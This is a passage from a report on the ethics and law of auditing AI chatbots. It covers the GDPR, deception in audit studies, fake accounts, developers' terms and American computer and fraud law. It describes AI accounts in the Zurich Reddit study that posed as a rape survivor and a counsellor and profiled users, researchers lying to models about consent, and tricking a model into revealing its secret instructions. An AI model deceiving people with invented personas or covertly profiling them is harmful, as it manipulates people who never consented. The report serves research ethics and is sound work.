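The American and European definitions therefore sort the same activities quite differently:

| What the auditor does | Human subject under the American rule? | Personal data under European law? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets an invented crime about a stranger | Probably not | Yes |
| Gets a stranger's correct, unlisted phone number | Quite possibly | Yes |
| Copies public professional profiles into a list | Usually not | Yes |
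| Phones a stranger to check an accusation | Probably | Yes |
| Asks volunteers to check replies about themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about someone who has died | No | Not under the GDPR itself |
| Uses an invented name | No | Not unless it fits a real person |

### The Holmen complaint

The best-known attempt to apply the GDPR to an invented crime is the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. He had asked the chatbot only who he was. The reply also got some details right, including his home town. Fortune (2025) sensibly reported only the outline of the reply.

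On 20 March 2025, the digital rights group noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority in its *Complaint* (2025), citing Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

Correcting a model may be harder than this suggests. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, and noyb believes this is because of web search. If so, the model itself may not have changed, and a version without search could still make false claims about him.

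In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority, and the last entry in noyb's log dates from June 2025. No regulator has yet decided in this case whether an invented crime breaches the duty of accuracy.

A ruling for Holmen would make audits more useful, because each false accusation an auditor elicits could be evidence that the developer had broken the law. The ruling might not settle the auditor's own responsibilities. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Binns and Edwards list as an open question whether people who use ChatGPT are controllers jointly with OpenAI or separately. The auditor is surely the controller of the audit's own files, whatever the answer is for the chatbot's reply.

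The duty of accuracy applies to those files too, but auditors can easily meet it by recording where each accusation came from. For example, they can note that a chatbot produced a false accusation about the caretaker on 3 May. A row that lists his name and an offence without that source is inaccurate.

### What European law requires of an auditor

These duties also fall on individuals. In October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined a private individual who had run a credit check on someone and published personal data without a lawful basis. The European Data Protection Board, in which Europe's national regulators coordinate their work, reports the case in *Norwegian DPA fines private individual for credit check* (2026). A campaigner working alone can also be a controller. An American auditor with no base in Europe is probably outside the law in most cases, even when some of the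 people named are European.

The auditor first needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Volunteers can consent. For strangers, auditors outside public universities usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires that the auditor have a real and lawful interest, that the use of the data be necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the person named not outweigh it. Finding out whether a popular chatbot defames people is a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show if the auditor could have answered the question using volunteers or invented names. The balance of interests depends on what the auditor expects the chatbot to produce and how many people will see it.

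Criminal accusations are subject to stricter rules. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, only public authorities may process data about criminal convictions and offences, unless EU or national law authorises others to do so with appropriate safeguards. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that these limits cover information about a prosecution even if the proceedings never established that the person committed the offence. British law, which closely follows the GDPR, expressly applies the limits to allegations.

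It isn't settled whether Article 10 covers a crime that a chatbot made up. An auditor could argue that a record of a proven falsehood is evidence that there was no conviction. But many auditors can only report that they found no support for an accusation, and they can't say even that until they have checked. A prudent auditor would assume that the limits apply and find out what national law allows before the test begins. An invented illness or affair raises a similar problem, because health and sex life are among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

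When a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 also requires it to inform that person within a month at the latest. The notice has to cover who holds the data, why, on what legal basis, where it came from and how to object. The auditor therefore has to write to the caretaker and tell him that it has been asking a chatbot about him.

There are exceptions if informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the research. The last exception rarely applies to a chatbot audit. Warning employers that they are being tested for discrimination would ruin the experiment, because they would change their behaviour. But the caretaker has no influence over the chatbot's answer, so telling him would not affect the test, especially once it is over. Auditors would therefore usually have to rely on disproportionate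 effort, which is easier to claim for 100,000 people than for 30.

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research, including those on how long a controller may keep data and when it must erase it, if the controller uses safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The definition of scientific research has been vague, which matters to auditors outside universities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) is the regulators' attempt to clarify it. The board adopted a version for public consultation on 15 April 2026, and the consultation closed on 25 June.

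The guidelines cover commercial bodies as well as universities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). Controllers must show that their work is genuinely scientific under six factors, including a methodical approach and adherence to ethical standards. A campaign group could make a reasonable case if it writes down its method beforehand and reports all its results, but it would struggle if it tries prompts until a chatbot says something shocking. EDPB (2026) also announced that it had set up a team to speed up its guidelines on anonymisation. Those will matter for coded results files, which are still personal data for an auditor who has the key.

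Journalism has its own exemption. Each country must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and must release journalists from some duties where necessary. The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly. It held in 2019 that a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube could qualify if his only purpose was to inform the public. A campaign group that publishes an audit might qualify by the same reasoning. But the exemptions vary a lot between countries and apply only as far as free expression requires. A newspaper may need to keep a false accusation on file to prove that its story is true, but it doesn't need to keep the home addresses of people it never writes about for that purpose.

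### A written assessment for 939 people

In his study of the professionals whom chatbots recommend, Żatuchin works through these duties in public, which few audits do. For each of the 939 people on his LinkedIn list, he recorded a name, professional headline, city or region, and profile link.

No ethics committee reviewed the study. Żatuchin explains that Estonian law requires committee review only when research uses special categories of data without consent, which his did not. He adds that nobody took part in the study, but he doesn't claim that it involved no personal data, which he treats as a separate question. The 939 people are living and identifiable, so building the list and comparing it with the chatbots' replies counted as processing their data, even though all of it was public. He also recognises that the stored replies contain personal data about people who were never on the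 list.

He relies on legitimate interest, and his company completed a written assessment before publication:

| Part of the assessment | Żatuchin's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody had measured whether chatbots recommend individual professionals, and this affects how buyers find them |
| Necessity | The question is whether a model names real people, so invented names can't answer it |
| Balance, for the study | People published these details so that clients would find them, nobody contacted them, and the study makes no decision about any of them |
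| Balance, against it | They don't know about the study, couldn't object beforehand, and the results bear on their professional visibility |

According to the assessment, the interest is strong enough, given certain safeguards. The list is kept in an access-controlled file, separate from the analysis. The company will delete it by 31 July 2028 unless a new assessment justifies keeping it. Anyone who objects can have their details removed and the figures recalculated.

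The reasoning on necessity has a gap. None of the prompts contained a name from the list, his main results don't depend on it, and the models named only 26 of the 939. So he didn't need the list to find out whether chatbots name real professionals, although he did need some list to show how misleading such lists can be. He could hardly have known this in advance, but an auditor who writes an assessment before the test should probably go back to it afterwards and delete whatever turned out to be unnecessary.

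Żatuchin identifies the duty to inform as the weakest part of his case. He claims the exception for disproportionate effort but calls this "contestable", because 939 people is not many and the data was only days old. He argues that he holds no contact details, and that finding 939 addresses would mean collecting more data than the study needs. He put a notice on the company's website instead.

This argument is weaker than it looks, since every row in the file links to a LinkedIn profile and LinkedIn has a messaging system. Messages to strangers there often cost money, and at five minutes each, 939 of them would take about 78 hours. That is a real burden for a single author, but it's about two weeks of work. A controller who claims the exception must take other measures, such as publishing the information, and the website notice satisfies that condition. But the notice is almost useless for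 telling an estate agent in Vilnius that she is on a list, because she would have to know about the study already to look for it.

Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in this kind of measurement. His company, Rankfor.AI, paid for the study, and he acknowledges that this could bias him towards finding a visibility gap, since evidence of one would help to sell its product. The company's own data protection officer approved the assessment, so nobody outside the firm checked whether the balance was fair. A list of professionals whom chatbots tend to overlook could also serve as a list of sales leads. Nothing suggests that Żatuchin used it that way, and he says that none of the company's clients are on it, but an explicit promise never to market to these people would have been an easy extra safeguard.

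The assessment wouldn't work unchanged for an audit of false accusations. Estate agents put their names online because they want strangers to find them. This strongly supports a study about recommendations, but people don't publish professional profiles so that someone can test whether a chatbot calls them a thief. The limits on criminal data might also apply. If the prompts were likely to produce claims about health or sex life, the Estonian requirement for committee review, which Żatuchin avoided, would probably apply too.

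### Two shorter statements

Most papers say much less. In November 2026 Wang and Song, who tested how models treat the names of 995 celebrities, stated that their study "involved no human subjects and collected no personal data from private individuals". Under the American definition this is very likely right, because they never contacted the celebrities and the facts they used came from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

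The one-sentence statement about human subjects wouldn't be enough in Europe, because public figures have data protection rights too. Binns and Edwards criticise OpenAI for implying otherwise. Wang and Song work in the United States and China, so the GDPR may not apply to them, and the risk of harm was low in any case. Their made-up texts gave a celebrity's name to an ordinary person, such as a plumber in Winnipeg. If the texts had given the plumber a criminal record, the statement would have been far too little.

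For *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) took the names of 19,998 voters from North Carolina's public voter file and asked three models to guess each voter's race. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were hosted services, so the names went to those companies. The researchers then linked the guesses to each voter's party registration and age. In their ethics statement, they described the sources as publicly available and wrote that the study "involved no interaction with human participants". Under consent, they wrote "not applicable".

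The statement's two points match the two halves of the American definition quite well. There was no interaction with the voters, and a public voter file is hard to call private. But the voters gave their details to an election office to vote, and probably few expected a researcher in Zurich to send their names to an AI company and ask its model to guess their race. Claude Haiku explicitly refused to guess for about a fifth of them. The GDPR treats data revealing racial origin as a special category, and a researcher bound by that law would have to justify both guessing the voters' race and transferring their data.

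Pipal and colleagues evidently knew that using public sources doesn't resolve every ethical question. In another part of the study, a research assistant judged the race and gender of 300 political science authors from their public profiles. The researchers plan to release only aggregate results for that part, "to protect the scholars whose perceived identities were coded".

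## Deception, fake accounts and the ethics of audit studies

Ethics boards regularly approve hiring audits, even though the fictitious applicants deceive employers who never agreed to take part. Parts of the defence of this deception are even stronger when the target is a chatbot, but researchers developed that defence for tests in which the employer bears most of the burden.

### Why researchers may lie to employers

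*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* shows how small the deception in an audit study can be. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually sending each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a first name that was distinctively Black, according to birth records, and the other a distinctively white one.

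Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A survey could hardly have produced these figures, because few employers would admit to favouring white applicants and some may not know they do.

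Each employer lost little time, about seven minutes on average if someone spent two minutes on each résumé. Employers also left roughly 390 messages for people who didn't exist.

Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, gave the defence of deception that later researchers usually cite. They argued that dishonesty is already common in the markets being tested, that discrimination does great social harm, that the experiment barely inconveniences employers, and that no other method is as accurate. The first point is the weakest, since other people's lies don't entitle a researcher to lie. The defence depends on the other three, especially accuracy, because an employer who knew about the test would probably behave better than usual.

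*Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) also describes safeguards. Researchers usually send a company only two or three applications, quickly decline any interview so that genuine applicants don't lose the place, and report only overall results. Bertrand and Mullainathan also protected the job seekers whose résumés they used as models for their fake ones. They took these résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago ones in Boston, and swapped in local schools and employers, so an employer was unlikely to recognise a real job seeker.

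Not everyone accepted the defence. In the 1990s a Swedish research council refused two proposed hiring audits after one of its members, the law professor Rolf Nygren, argued that they put employers' reputations and money at risk. Zschirnt reports that Norwegian researchers then didn't apply for funding because they expected a refusal too. A Swedish board approved such a study in 2006. Three Swedish studies published the following year all found discrimination, so the caution that protected employers had also left job seekers with foreign names waiting more than a decade for the evidence.

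Crabtree and Dhima (2022), in *Auditing ethics*, propose weighing an audit's harms and benefits against those of other ways to study discrimination. This comparison can favour an audit, if the alternative is a survey in which many people would give polite but false answers, but it can also count against one. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study of members of parliament in which every letter came from a real constituent and expressed that person's real opinion. The letters contained nothing false, although the politicians presumably didn't know about the study.

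The question also has to be important enough to justify the deception. Sandvig and colleagues contrast hiring audits with a 2001 study of customer service by a Columbia University business professor, who wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university for libel and emotional distress. His method resembled a hiring audit, but the knowledge it could produce was much less valuable, and the lie was a serious accusation that a restaurant owner could hardly ignore.

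### What carries over to a chatbot

Deceiving people is wrong largely because it gets them to do things they might have refused to do had they known the truth. An employer who reads a fake résumé loses minutes she would have spent on something else. A chatbot doesn't lose time in this way, there is no good evidence that a question about an invented lawsuit harms it, and the computing costs the developer very little. The objection that researchers have debated for decades in hiring studies therefore mostly doesn't apply to audits of chatbots.

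The defence doesn't cover the person named in a chatbot audit. The employer in a hiring audit invited strangers to apply for a job and has a legal duty not to discriminate, whereas the caretaker did nothing to invite the test and has no duty that the test could show he broke. The public interest may still be large, but the claim that no other method would work is usually false, because auditors can answer most of the same questions by using volunteers.

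The rules on confidentiality also have to change for chatbot audits. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 111 employers favoured the white-sounding names and 46 favoured the Black-sounding ones. Any one employer's result might be due to chance, so naming the employers would add nothing to the study. A chatbot audit usually concerns one company's product, and readers need to know which. The person named in the chatbot's outputs should get the anonymity that hiring researchers give to employers.

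Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers donate money or time to the communities an audit might affect, and register the donation beforehand. They expect this to discourage trivial or unnecessarily large studies. It would probably do the same for chatbot audits, since an auditor who had to give $20 for every stranger's name would think harder about whether the test needed 600 names. But a donation to a community wouldn't help a caretaker whose employer sees the audit's spreadsheet, so it can't replace the safeguards.

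Riach and Rich also object to deceiving testers, the people who pose as applicants, even though they accept deceiving employers. The same objection applies to AI audits. Assistants and paid crowd workers who enter prompts may get sexual images or accusations against someone they know, so the auditor should tell them beforehand what the test is for and what it may produce.

### What a sock puppet can show

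A prompt sent through a programming interface normally arrives without history. An ordinary user's question may come with a memory of past chats, a location, an age setting, and instructions the developer has added to the app. A sock puppet lets the auditor see the answers such a user would get. Sandvig and colleagues add that researchers can give fake accounts characteristics that real volunteers may not want to discuss, such as being poor or having HIV.

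How much harm the pretence can do depends on who else comes into contact with the account:

| What the account pretends to be | What it could reveal | Whom it could mislead or burden |
|---|---|---|
| A user with weeks of ordinary chats | Whether memory changes what the chatbot writes about someone | Hardly anyone, if the chats stay private |
| A former partner who sounds obsessed | Whether warning signs stop the chatbot from giving out an address | Staff who review alarming chats, and possibly the police |
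| A 14-year-old | Whether the service applies its rules for minors | Child-safety staff |
| A member of a social network where the chatbot answers in public | What other members would see | Those members, the moderators and the person named |
| Someone asking for a correction | Whether the developer's complaints process works | Support staff, and people with real complaints |

Posing as an obsessed former partner is a useful test but a risky one. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and that it may refer an imminent threat to the police. A convincing sock puppet could take a reviewer's time away from a real case, or lead the police to visit the home of the person the account claims to be looking for. An auditor can test for warning signs without writing an explicit threat, and the person being sought should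 be a volunteer who knows about the test and can explain it to anyone who calls.

Real users can replace sock puppets in some audits. *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?* (Matias, 2014) describes a study by Sandvig's group in which 40 people came to a laboratory, signed consent forms, and compared all their friends' posts with the ones Facebook had chosen to show them. More than 60 per cent had been unaware or unsure that an algorithm chose the posts. The study used no fake accounts, but the researchers' app also collected data about the participants' friends, who had not signed consent forms. An auditor who asks volunteers to share their chats could likewise collect data about everyone mentioned in them without those people's consent.

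### Whether boards should approve fake accounts

Using a fake account usually breaks a service's terms of use. This raises legal questions about permission. It also raises a moral question, since the auditor agreed to the terms when opening the account.

Ess (2018), in *research ethics again*, asked a mailing list for internet researchers about a project that required a few students, who were legally minors, to open fake Facebook accounts and play roles. Christopher Richter, a communication scholar, replied that making anyone break a contract for a study is unethical on its face, and asked whether the researchers would later tell the people they had deceived. Dan Burk, a law professor, argued that breaking such a contract isn't always wrong, because users can't negotiate the terms. He added that minors generally can't make binding contracts.

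Kalev Leetaru, who had interviewed American boards for a series of articles, wrote in 2018 that they now "fairly routinely" approved violations of terms of use, including networks of fake accounts and large numbers of false requests. Another member of the list recalled that her university's board had shown no interest in a colleague's use of fake accounts to study teenagers' selfies. These are a few people's impressions, and nobody on the list offered a count, but they suggest that board approval was weak evidence that anyone had thought about the deception.

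Hiring researchers have used deception in audits for longer than computer scientists have. Zschirnt notes that their fictitious applicants needed email addresses, and that Yahoo's terms, for example, required users to give true information about themselves. She knew of no case where breaking such terms had led to legal trouble. One team in California avoided the problem by setting up its own email service.

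A board could sensibly consider a rule's purpose. Rules against fake accounts mainly protect other users from spam and impersonation, and an account that only talks to a chatbot in private poses little threat to them. If enforcing the rule would mainly keep critics from checking the product, the promise to obey it has much less moral weight. But if the account will post where other people read and reply, the rule protects the same people the study would deceive.

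### The Princeton privacy emails

In late 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. They built software to search each site for a suitable email address. The software sent a message describing the study if an address was fairly likely to be suitable, or one or several emails that appeared to come from ordinary users if it was more likely.

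Goodwin's *The Princeton University Data Access Research* (2022) explains that the emails asked only how the site handled requests, but demanded an answer within time limits. Many recipients took them as the first step towards a lawsuit. They included nonprofits and bloggers, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) warned that many businesses would have to pay outside lawyers to work out a reply.

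Princeton's ethics board had ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, because it was about websites' practices and the emails didn't ask for personal information. The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, stopped the emails on 15 December, apologised, and told recipients to ignore them. He also wrote that the team knew of no adverse consequences for sites that didn't reply. That may well be true, but a blogger who received a legal-sounding email with a deadline couldn't have known it.

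The team deleted all the replies at the end of the month, so the time and money that recipients spent produced no findings. The replies may not have been very useful as data anyway, since some sites probably wrote a policy only because the email had frightened them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* suggests that the study may also have made it harder for people to use their privacy rights. Site owners who have received a fake request have some reason to doubt real ones later.

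The Princeton study went wrong because its emails were, or at least seemed, much riskier to ignore than the job applications sent in hiring audits, which employers expect and can discard without consequence. The burden fell hardest on the smallest sites.

### The Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Volunteers and company employees maintain the kernel by reviewing proposed changes, called patches. Wu and Lu sent them four patches they called "hypocrite commits", which looked like helpful fixes but were meant to introduce flaws. None got past review, and one turned out to be a valid fix, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical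 Advisory Board findings* (2021).

The researchers hadn't consulted an ethics board before sending the patches, because they saw the project as a study of a process, not of people. When the paper's abstract drew complaints that autumn, they went to the board, which exempted the study. Help Net Security's *University of Minnesota researchers fail to understand consent* questions how a test of developers' reactions to sabotage could not be a study of people, and suggests that somebody may have misled the board. A leading security conference also accepted the paper. Corbet (2021) reports in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* that the paper's four reviewers placed it in the top 5 per cent of submissions.

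The worst of the damage began in April 2021, when the same group sent more patches. The university maintains that these were honest, if poor, work, but the kernel's maintainers suspected another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. They then rechecked more than 400 earlier patches from Minnesota, most of which were fine. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. The four bad patches had taken little time to review, but once the maintainers knew about the deception, they had to doubt everything else the university had sent.

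The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explained that the researchers couldn't have asked the maintainers for permission, because the maintainers would then have looked out for the bad patches. The same argument justifies hiring audits, but the Linux researchers could have asked someone else. Companies that hire people to attack their computers often tell one executive and leave the rest of the staff unaware. Similarly, a few senior kernel developers could have agreed to the test, set limits, and made sure that no flawed patch got through, without the reviewers knowing. A hiring audit of 1,300 separate employers has no equivalent person to ask.

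### AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model first predicted the recipient's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

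This time the ethics committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible, and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead even though the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. They told the moderators only after the experiment was over. The moderators made the study public in April 2025, and Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish the results.

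The researchers had a serious argument for running the test in secret, since other people could easily use AI to manipulate forums like this one, and telling users would have changed how they responded. They also checked each comment by hand before posting it. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion using a copy of the forum's posts, without posting any replies there. The Zurich study is hard to justify under Crabtree and Dhima's comparison with other methods, because the alternative gave up some realism but didn't deceive any of the forum's users.

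The researchers also lied to the model in their instructions for guessing people's characteristics, telling it that the users had given informed consent. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok falsely told it that the people in their photographs had not consented. Both groups lied to a model, but the Zurich lie was worse because it made it easier to profile people who had never been asked for consent, while the Reuters lie tested a safeguard on willing subjects.

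### How an audit of a model could repeat these mistakes

The Princeton and Minnesota boards apparently concentrated on what a study would find out about individuals, which in both cases was very little. The harm came from what people did when they believed the message they received. A contributor to *ethical incident*, a discussion of the Linux case among internet researchers, distinguished between approval for testing on "human subjects" and the possibility of harming humans. To catch the second problem, a board could ask what a conscientious recipient would do after reading the message, and how heavy a burden that would be for the person least able to bear it.

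Most chatbot audits have no human recipient, so they would easily pass this test on deception, but a few natural extensions would not. For example, an auditor who sent developers 500 complaints from invented people, to see whether they correct false accusations, would repeat the Princeton study almost exactly. Staff would investigate harms that never happened, real victims would wait longer, and the company might start to treat every complaint as a possible test. The British study of members of parliament offers a better model. People who have found falsehoods about themselves could send real complaints and share the replies with the auditor.

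An auditor testing whether a chatbot repeats planted falsehoods could cause problems like those in the Minnesota case. If the auditor added a false claim to Wikipedia, volunteer editors would have to find and remove it, and some readers would believe it in the meantime. If the editors learned who was responsible, they might also recheck everything else that person had written. The BBC reporter who planted a story about hot dogs avoided this by making the claim about himself and posting it on his own website.

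The Zurich case is most relevant to chatbots that answer in public. An auditor might post a question on X that assumes something false about a real person, where Grok can reply, to see whether other users challenge the answer. Those users would be part of an experiment they didn't know about, and the person named could be harmed. The auditor could instead show paid volunteers the same exchange on a private copy of the page, with an invented name, and tell them the truth as soon as they had answered.

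## What permission the auditor needs

An auditor who opens an account under a false name, or tells a chatbot to write something defamatory as a test, has probably broken the developer's rules. Breaking those rules isn't necessarily illegal, and neither the rules nor the law settles whether the test was wrong. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) notes that many academics either ignore the legal risk or assume that their ethics board has dealt with it. It recommends treating law and ethics as separate inquiries. The developer's terms also need their own review.

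The three answers often differ for the same test:

| Test | Developer's terms | Law | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a neutral question about a stranger | Normally allowed | Usually lawful in the US; auditors under European law need a legal basis | Doubtful if volunteers could answer the question |
| Ordering a false accusation against a volunteer | Often banned | Usually lawful if it stays private | Hard to object to |
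| Opening a fake account to chat in private | Often banned | Probably not a crime in the US | A minor deception of a company |
| Requesting a sexual image of a consenting adult | Often banned | Lawful in England and Wales if the consent covers the request | Acceptable if the consent is real and the service can be trusted with the photo |
| Requesting a sexual image of a stranger | Normally banned | A crime in England and Wales without a reasonable excuse | Wrong when a volunteer would do |
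| Requesting a sexual image of a child | Banned | A serious crime | Wrong |

### What developers' terms forbid

Most developers have a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the model, and terms of service, which make that list part of a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that usage policies generally ban prompts that elicit undesirable outputs, including many outputs that would be legal. It found that the leading companies' terms at the time prohibited independent evaluation of most of the sensitive flaws in their models.

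These rules are aimed at abusers, but an auditor often has to type exactly what an abuser would. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had to try making deceptive voice clones to find out whether ElevenLabs enforced its ban on them.

A neutral question about someone rarely breaks a developer's rule against requesting harmful content, because it doesn't ask for any. Neutral questions also give the strongest evidence about false accusations. Loaded questions and questions with false premises may break the rule, and directly ordering the model to write a falsehood about a named person is the clearest breach. Developers change their terms often, so an auditor should read the current version before starting and save a dated copy.

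### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension matters more for chatbots than it did for search engines, because most of the leading models require an account and outsiders can't see other users' replies. A suspended auditor may also lose access needed for unrelated work.

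The threat affects which tests people run. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder problems, for instance by testing text when images would be more revealing. If auditors follow that incentive, published audits may provide the least information about the most damaging outputs.

A developer could also sue for breach of contract. Xiao and colleagues point out that a company can usually recover close to nothing in damages from a researcher, unless the research seriously damaged its site. They cite X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected data from the platform for its research. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims under a state law against lawsuits that punish speech on public issues, and refused to let X recover for harm to its reputation. X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for campaign groups, but even a successful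 defence can take years.

Lawyers may advise a client to break a contract if the benefit is worth the likely consequences, but they may not help with a crime or fraud. Xiao and colleagues observe that the consequences also depend on who takes the risk. A graduate student might lose a visa over a dispute that a tenured professor can survive.

### Fictitious accounts and computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorized access, which would make using a fake account a federal crime.

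Christian Sandvig, who had helped to define the algorithm audit, and other researchers sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some of them planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. In 2018 the court recognised that they had a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), it dismissed the case because it concluded that the CFAA didn't cover what they planned to do, a ruling that gave them most of what they wanted.

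One trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a year later the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was not allowed. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

An auditor who signs up for a public chatbot under an invented name is in much the same position as the researchers in Sandvig's case. An auditor who gets around a paywall, uses a stolen password or returns under a new name after a ban is in a weaker position, because the company has refused them access altogether.

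In 2022 the Justice Department added a policy against charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Prosecutors can change this policy, and it may not cover tests for false accusations, which aren't a security flaw in the usual sense. As of CyberScoop's 2026 article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the department still hadn't issued the AI guidance that the security company HackerOne had requested. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

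### When a lie becomes fraud

Xiao and colleagues wanted to test whether simple disguises and borrowed or altered identity cards could fool online age checks. They designed the study to avoid any unauthorized access, but then found that the deception itself posed a bigger legal problem under fraud law.

The broadest federal offence is wire fraud. A prosecutor has to prove a deception that mattered, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had worked. Nearly anything done online satisfies the interstate communications element, so the dispute is usually about the others.

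The Reuters reporters deceived Grok when they told it that the people in their photographs hadn't consented, and it isn't settled how far fraud law covers lies told to a machine. Prosecutors argued that it covered such deception in the case of Aaron Swartz, who disguised his computer while downloading academic articles in bulk, but that case ended without a verdict. The reporters' better defence would be that Grok's owner lost no property, since they got pictures of themselves from a service that made such pictures for its users.

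Two common shortcuts would weaken this defence. An auditor who opens 20 free accounts under false names to avoid paying for access has arguably obtained a paid service by deception. Tricking a model into revealing the company's secret instructions is also riskier than tricking it into accepting an invented lawsuit, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property.

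Courts have sometimes protected people who deceive a business to expose it. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a case about undercover reporters at an eye clinic, an appeals court held that a plan to publicise bad practices "is not a fraudulent scheme". Other undercover reporters have lost their cases on other grounds. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price, tell no more lies than the study needs, and obtain nothing of value beyond the result.

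Fraud law may also give governments a way to punish research they dislike. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had revealed that a state website was leaking private data. An auditor who finds that a government chatbot gives out people's addresses could face the same reaction.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also prohibits breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In 2024 it decided against a new exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, but in its view common research techniques don't violate section 1201 anyway.

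Auditing a chatbot by typing misleading prompts into an account the auditor is entitled to use doesn't normally break a digital lock. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* cautions that good-faith AI research still has no clear legal safe harbor, which would protect people who follow stated rules. Security research has an exemption, but someone who breaks encryption to study bias or defamation probably can't use it. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

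### Sexual images under American law

Eliciting a false accusation in a private chat is rarely illegal, but making a sexual image of a real person can itself be a crime, whatever the auditor intended.

American law is strictest about real children. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) explains that the Constitution protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as speech, but not faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. Images of entirely invented children can also be illegal. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a federal law that covers such images if they are obscene, and a Wisconsin case in which prosecutors used it against a man accused of making them with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

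The law has no general exception for people who test whether AI models produce child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports on Stanford research recommending that Congress create one, so that companies can test their own models without fear of prosecution. Arkansas exempts some testing from its state law, but that doesn't protect anyone from federal charges. If developers are afraid to run these tests, an outside auditor shouldn't attempt them. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report all such material, whether or not it is legal, so the police could well learn of an auditor's experiment.

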